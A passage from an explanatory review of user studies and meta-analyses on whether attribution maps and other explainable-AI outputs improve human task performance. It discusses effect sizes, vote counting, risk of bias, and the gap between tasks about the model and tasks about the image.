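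After an experiment, researchers can easily fit the theory to any result by claiming that the map allowed verification if it helped and did not if it failed. A fair test would measure verifiability in advance. Researchers could show one group only the highlighted region and the model's answer, and record how well they can tell whether the answer is right. A second group would then make full decisions with or without the map. If the theory is correct, the map should help the second group most on the pictures that the first group could check, provided people without the map tend to overlook the highlighted regions.

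## What reviews and meta-analyses find

Most experiments on attribution maps test one network on one task, often with a few dozen people per group, so it is hard to tell which results would hold elsewhere. Müller reviewed the studies of maps for images to find when maps help. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) did a meta-analysis, which means converting the results of many experiments to a common unit and averaging them. It covers explanations from explainable AI (XAI) for text and tables as well as images.

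### How Müller selected and counted studies

Müller searched four databases in February 2024, followed up citations and included 68 user studies from 52 publications. To qualify, a study had to show people maps computed from a real deep network and measure how well those people did at a task. Müller left out studies that collected only ratings or preferences, and studies with simulated explanations, such as boxes drawn by hand. Each study also had to compare the maps with AI without explanations, other maps, another kind of explanation or random guessing.

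Müller set no minimum standard for sample size or statistics because he wanted to cover as many conditions as possible. Only 52.9% of the studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 61.8% tested people without special training, and 57.4% used Grad-CAM.

Forty-seven of the studies compared giving people a map with giving them no explanation. Of these, 55.3% found a benefit, 70.2% found no effect and 29.8% found a harmful effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can have several outcomes. The study of diabetic retinopathy by Sayres and colleagues, for example, counts in all three groups.

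Müller warns against reading too much into these figures, since a study counts as finding a benefit whether the maps helped in every condition or in just one. This kind of tally, called vote counting, ignores effect size and the number of participants. A study with many conditions is also more likely to find a significant result by chance. If maps had no effect and a study made six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, it would have about a one in four chance of finding at least one significant difference.

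### Tasks about the model and tasks about the image

Results in the review differ most by task. In Müller's list of results, about two thirds of the studies with a task about the model, such as predicting its answers or finding its faults, found at least one benefit over the baseline. About one third of the studies with a task about the image, such as identifying a bird, found one.

Only five studies make up that third, and just one of them, the retinopathy study, tested ordinary classification with an AI's help. It found a gain only for diseased eyes. Of the other four, one compared patches chosen by real attribution methods with patches chosen at random. Two used maps to teach people to tell similar categories apart and then tested what they had learned. The last gave maps to experienced chess players, who chose better moves with one kind of map and worse moves with two others.

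The evidence that maps help with tasks about the model is most consistent for finding biases and bugs. In interviews, professional AI developers described using maps to form and test ideas about which features a network relied on. But maps can also narrow the search too early. Some experts stopped looking for more bugs after a few examples showed them an apparent problem.

Maps consistently failed to help people understand why a network confuses similar classes, such as the two fox species. Like Colin and colleagues, Müller attributes this to maps showing which parts of an image influence the network but not what it detects there. Fel and colleagues tested in 2023 whether adding that information, in the form of concepts, would help. According to Müller, combining maps and concepts helped people find biases but did not help them understand such confusions. This weakens the proposed explanation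 of the fox result and makes it more likely that there was no simple rule to learn.

The contrast between "two thirds" and "one third" depends partly on how one reviewer, Müller, classified the tasks. Müller counts HIVE's task of judging whether a model's answer was right as a task about the model, but counts the very similar task that Nguyen and colleagues used as one about the image. Müller acknowledges that structurally identical tasks can be classified differently.

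### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Maps usually helped with tasks about the model when the model's answer was wrong, but they helped with tasks about the image only when the answer was right. Müller finds this plausible because maps should help people notice a mistake in the first kind of task and find the evidence for the correct class in the second.

Another possible explanation is that maps only make people more or less inclined to accept the model's answers, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people tend to expect a model to be right. A map that only made them more doubtful would improve their predictions of wrong answers and worsen their predictions of right ones. This fits the studies behind Müller's finding, in which maps gave no benefit or did harm when the model was right. In tasks about the image, a map that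 only made people accept more answers would help when the model was right and do harm when it was wrong. However, where maps helped with wrong answers and did no harm on right ones, people did gain overall.

The evidence on images is also thinner. Müller cites the retinopathy study and experiments in which people learned from a network's correct classifications. These include the leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues, which Müller otherwise treats as a task about the model.

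### Does a better map help more?

Müller concludes that the choice of attribution method had surprisingly little impact, which seems at odds with the raw counts. Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of the maps, 47.4% found differences in performance, 23.7% found none, and the rest did not compare the versions. But the differences were most prominent when people had to recognise an object from only the patches that a method ranked highest, which is rarely how anyone uses a map. In one of the exceptions, Grad-CAM helped people notice that a network relied on an artefact in the data, whereas people with Integrated Gradients did no better than chance.

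Even deliberately bad maps often made no difference. People guessed the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps, probably because knowing where the wrinkles are does not tell them how many years the wrinkles represent. But in a simulated quality-control task, where people needed to know where to look for faults, misplaced highlights made them do worse than no highlights.

Making maps more faithful is unlikely to help people much in tasks where false maps do no harm. An experiment comparing B-cos maps with gradient maps should therefore use a task that people cannot do well without knowing where the evidence is.

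Of the 25 studies that compared plain maps with extended maps or other types of explanation, 76% found the plain maps inferior. Müller points out that researchers often design such studies to show the strengths of a new method, so this is weak evidence about how the alternatives would do in a neutral test.

### The unit of Haag's meta-analysis

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people made decisions that were either right or wrong, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan, whether a hotel review was fake or whether a mushroom was edible. About eight of the articles involve pictures.

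These experiments differ in difficulty, so an improvement of three percentage points may be large in one and trivial in another. Haag therefore used the standardised mean difference (SMD), which divides the difference between two groups by the typical spread of individual scores:

$$\text{SMD}=\frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanations}-\text{mean accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of people's accuracy}}$$

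If people average 73% with explanations and 70% without, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.3. Haag used a version called Hedges' $g$, which corrects a slight overestimate in small samples.

The pooled effect is a weighted average. In the usual form of such a model, study $i$ with effect $g_i$ gets the weight $w_i$:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,g_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

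Here $v_i$ is the study's sampling variance, which is the uncertainty due to its limited sample, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects between studies. Large studies have a small $v_i$ and get more weight. In this model, the effect of explanations can differ between studies, so $\hat\mu$ estimates the average effect.

### A large gain from AI, a small one from explanations

| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
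|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attribution, against AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples, against AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and related rules, against AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The first row combines the benefit of the AI's answer with the benefit of the explanation. The second row shows the effect of the explanation by itself, which is much smaller, so most of the gain over working alone seems to come from the answer.

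An SMD of 0.09 amounts to roughly one more right decision in every 100 to 200. This estimate uses standard deviations from *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which lists them for a smaller set of experiments of this type. In its comparison of AI with and without explanations, they range from about 5 to 12 percentage points, so an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of about 0.4 to 1.1 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen person without them 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. For the comparison with no help, the figure is about 64%.

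Vote counting can also mislead when the effect is this small. Suppose the true effect were 0.09 in every experiment and each had 100 people per group. Only about one experiment in ten would find a significant difference, and a reviewer who tallied significant results would conclude that explanations have no effect. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

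Feature attribution is the only one of the three types of explanation with a significant effect of its own, but it may not be the best type, because the differences between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). This category also includes highlighted words and lists of important facts about a borrower, so 0.11 is not an estimate for maps of images.

The estimate has hardly changed as evidence has accumulated. Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles and found an effect of 0.07 compared with AI alone (interval −0.15 to 0.30). *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) found 0.09 from 14 papers (interval −0.01 to 0.18). The result became significant in 2026 because the interval narrowed. The three analyses share some data, so they are not independent. The earliest has almost no bearing on attribution maps, because only two of its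 articles used images. One of these tested confidence scores, and the other tested examples and rules.

### Weaker studies report larger benefits

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for example, how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they excluded participants afterwards and whether they chose which results to report. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

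| Risk of bias | SMD against AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

These groups differ statistically significantly (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls from 0.09 to 0.07 and is no longer significant. Haag concludes that the real benefit of explanations is probably smaller than the main estimate.

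That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. The high-risk group contains only four studies, and their tasks may have been better suited to explanations. Haag reports the result for studies with some concerns as significant, which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. The result for low-risk studies doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. With a standard deviation of 10 points, its interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.4. In the comparison with no help, low-risk studies found a larger effect than those with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), although the difference could be due to chance.

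### What the average leaves out

An average effect near zero can include both large benefits and large harms. Haag estimates that about half of the variation between results in the comparison with AI alone is not due to sampling error. After Haag removed five unusual results, that share fell to 15% and the estimated average effect was 0.10. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably lie. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, or from about six points worse to seven points better if the standard deviation is 10 points. This range is uncertain because it is based on only 11 comparisons, but it is a reason not to apply the average to any particular hospital or test laboratory.

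Haag had to exclude many studies to make the rest comparable. The analysis omits experiments in which people predicted the model's answers, such as the husky experiment, and those in which people saw explanations only while learning and not during the decision. These are two of the settings where Müller found the best evidence that maps help. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as in the BagNet study with ophthalmologists.

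The two syntheses therefore conflict much less than "maps can help" and "explanations add almost nothing" might suggest. They share only one publication, the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Their questions overlap on decisions made with an AI's advice, and there both found little or no average benefit from explanations. Haag's figure does not measure whether a map would help a developer find a fault sooner or understand the model better. It measures only accuracy, so it would show no benefit from an explanation that saved time without changing the decisions.

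### Few model-inherent maps

Neither synthesis can show whether model-inherent maps help people more than post-hoc ones. Müller's review doesn't mention B-cos networks. It includes four experiments from HIVE, so at least one of its publications tested a model-inherent map, BagNet's, but it doesn't compare such maps as a group with post-hoc ones. Haag wanted to examine more possible influences on the effect, but found that most of the available studies used post-hoc methods, and lists the comparison with interpretable models as future research.
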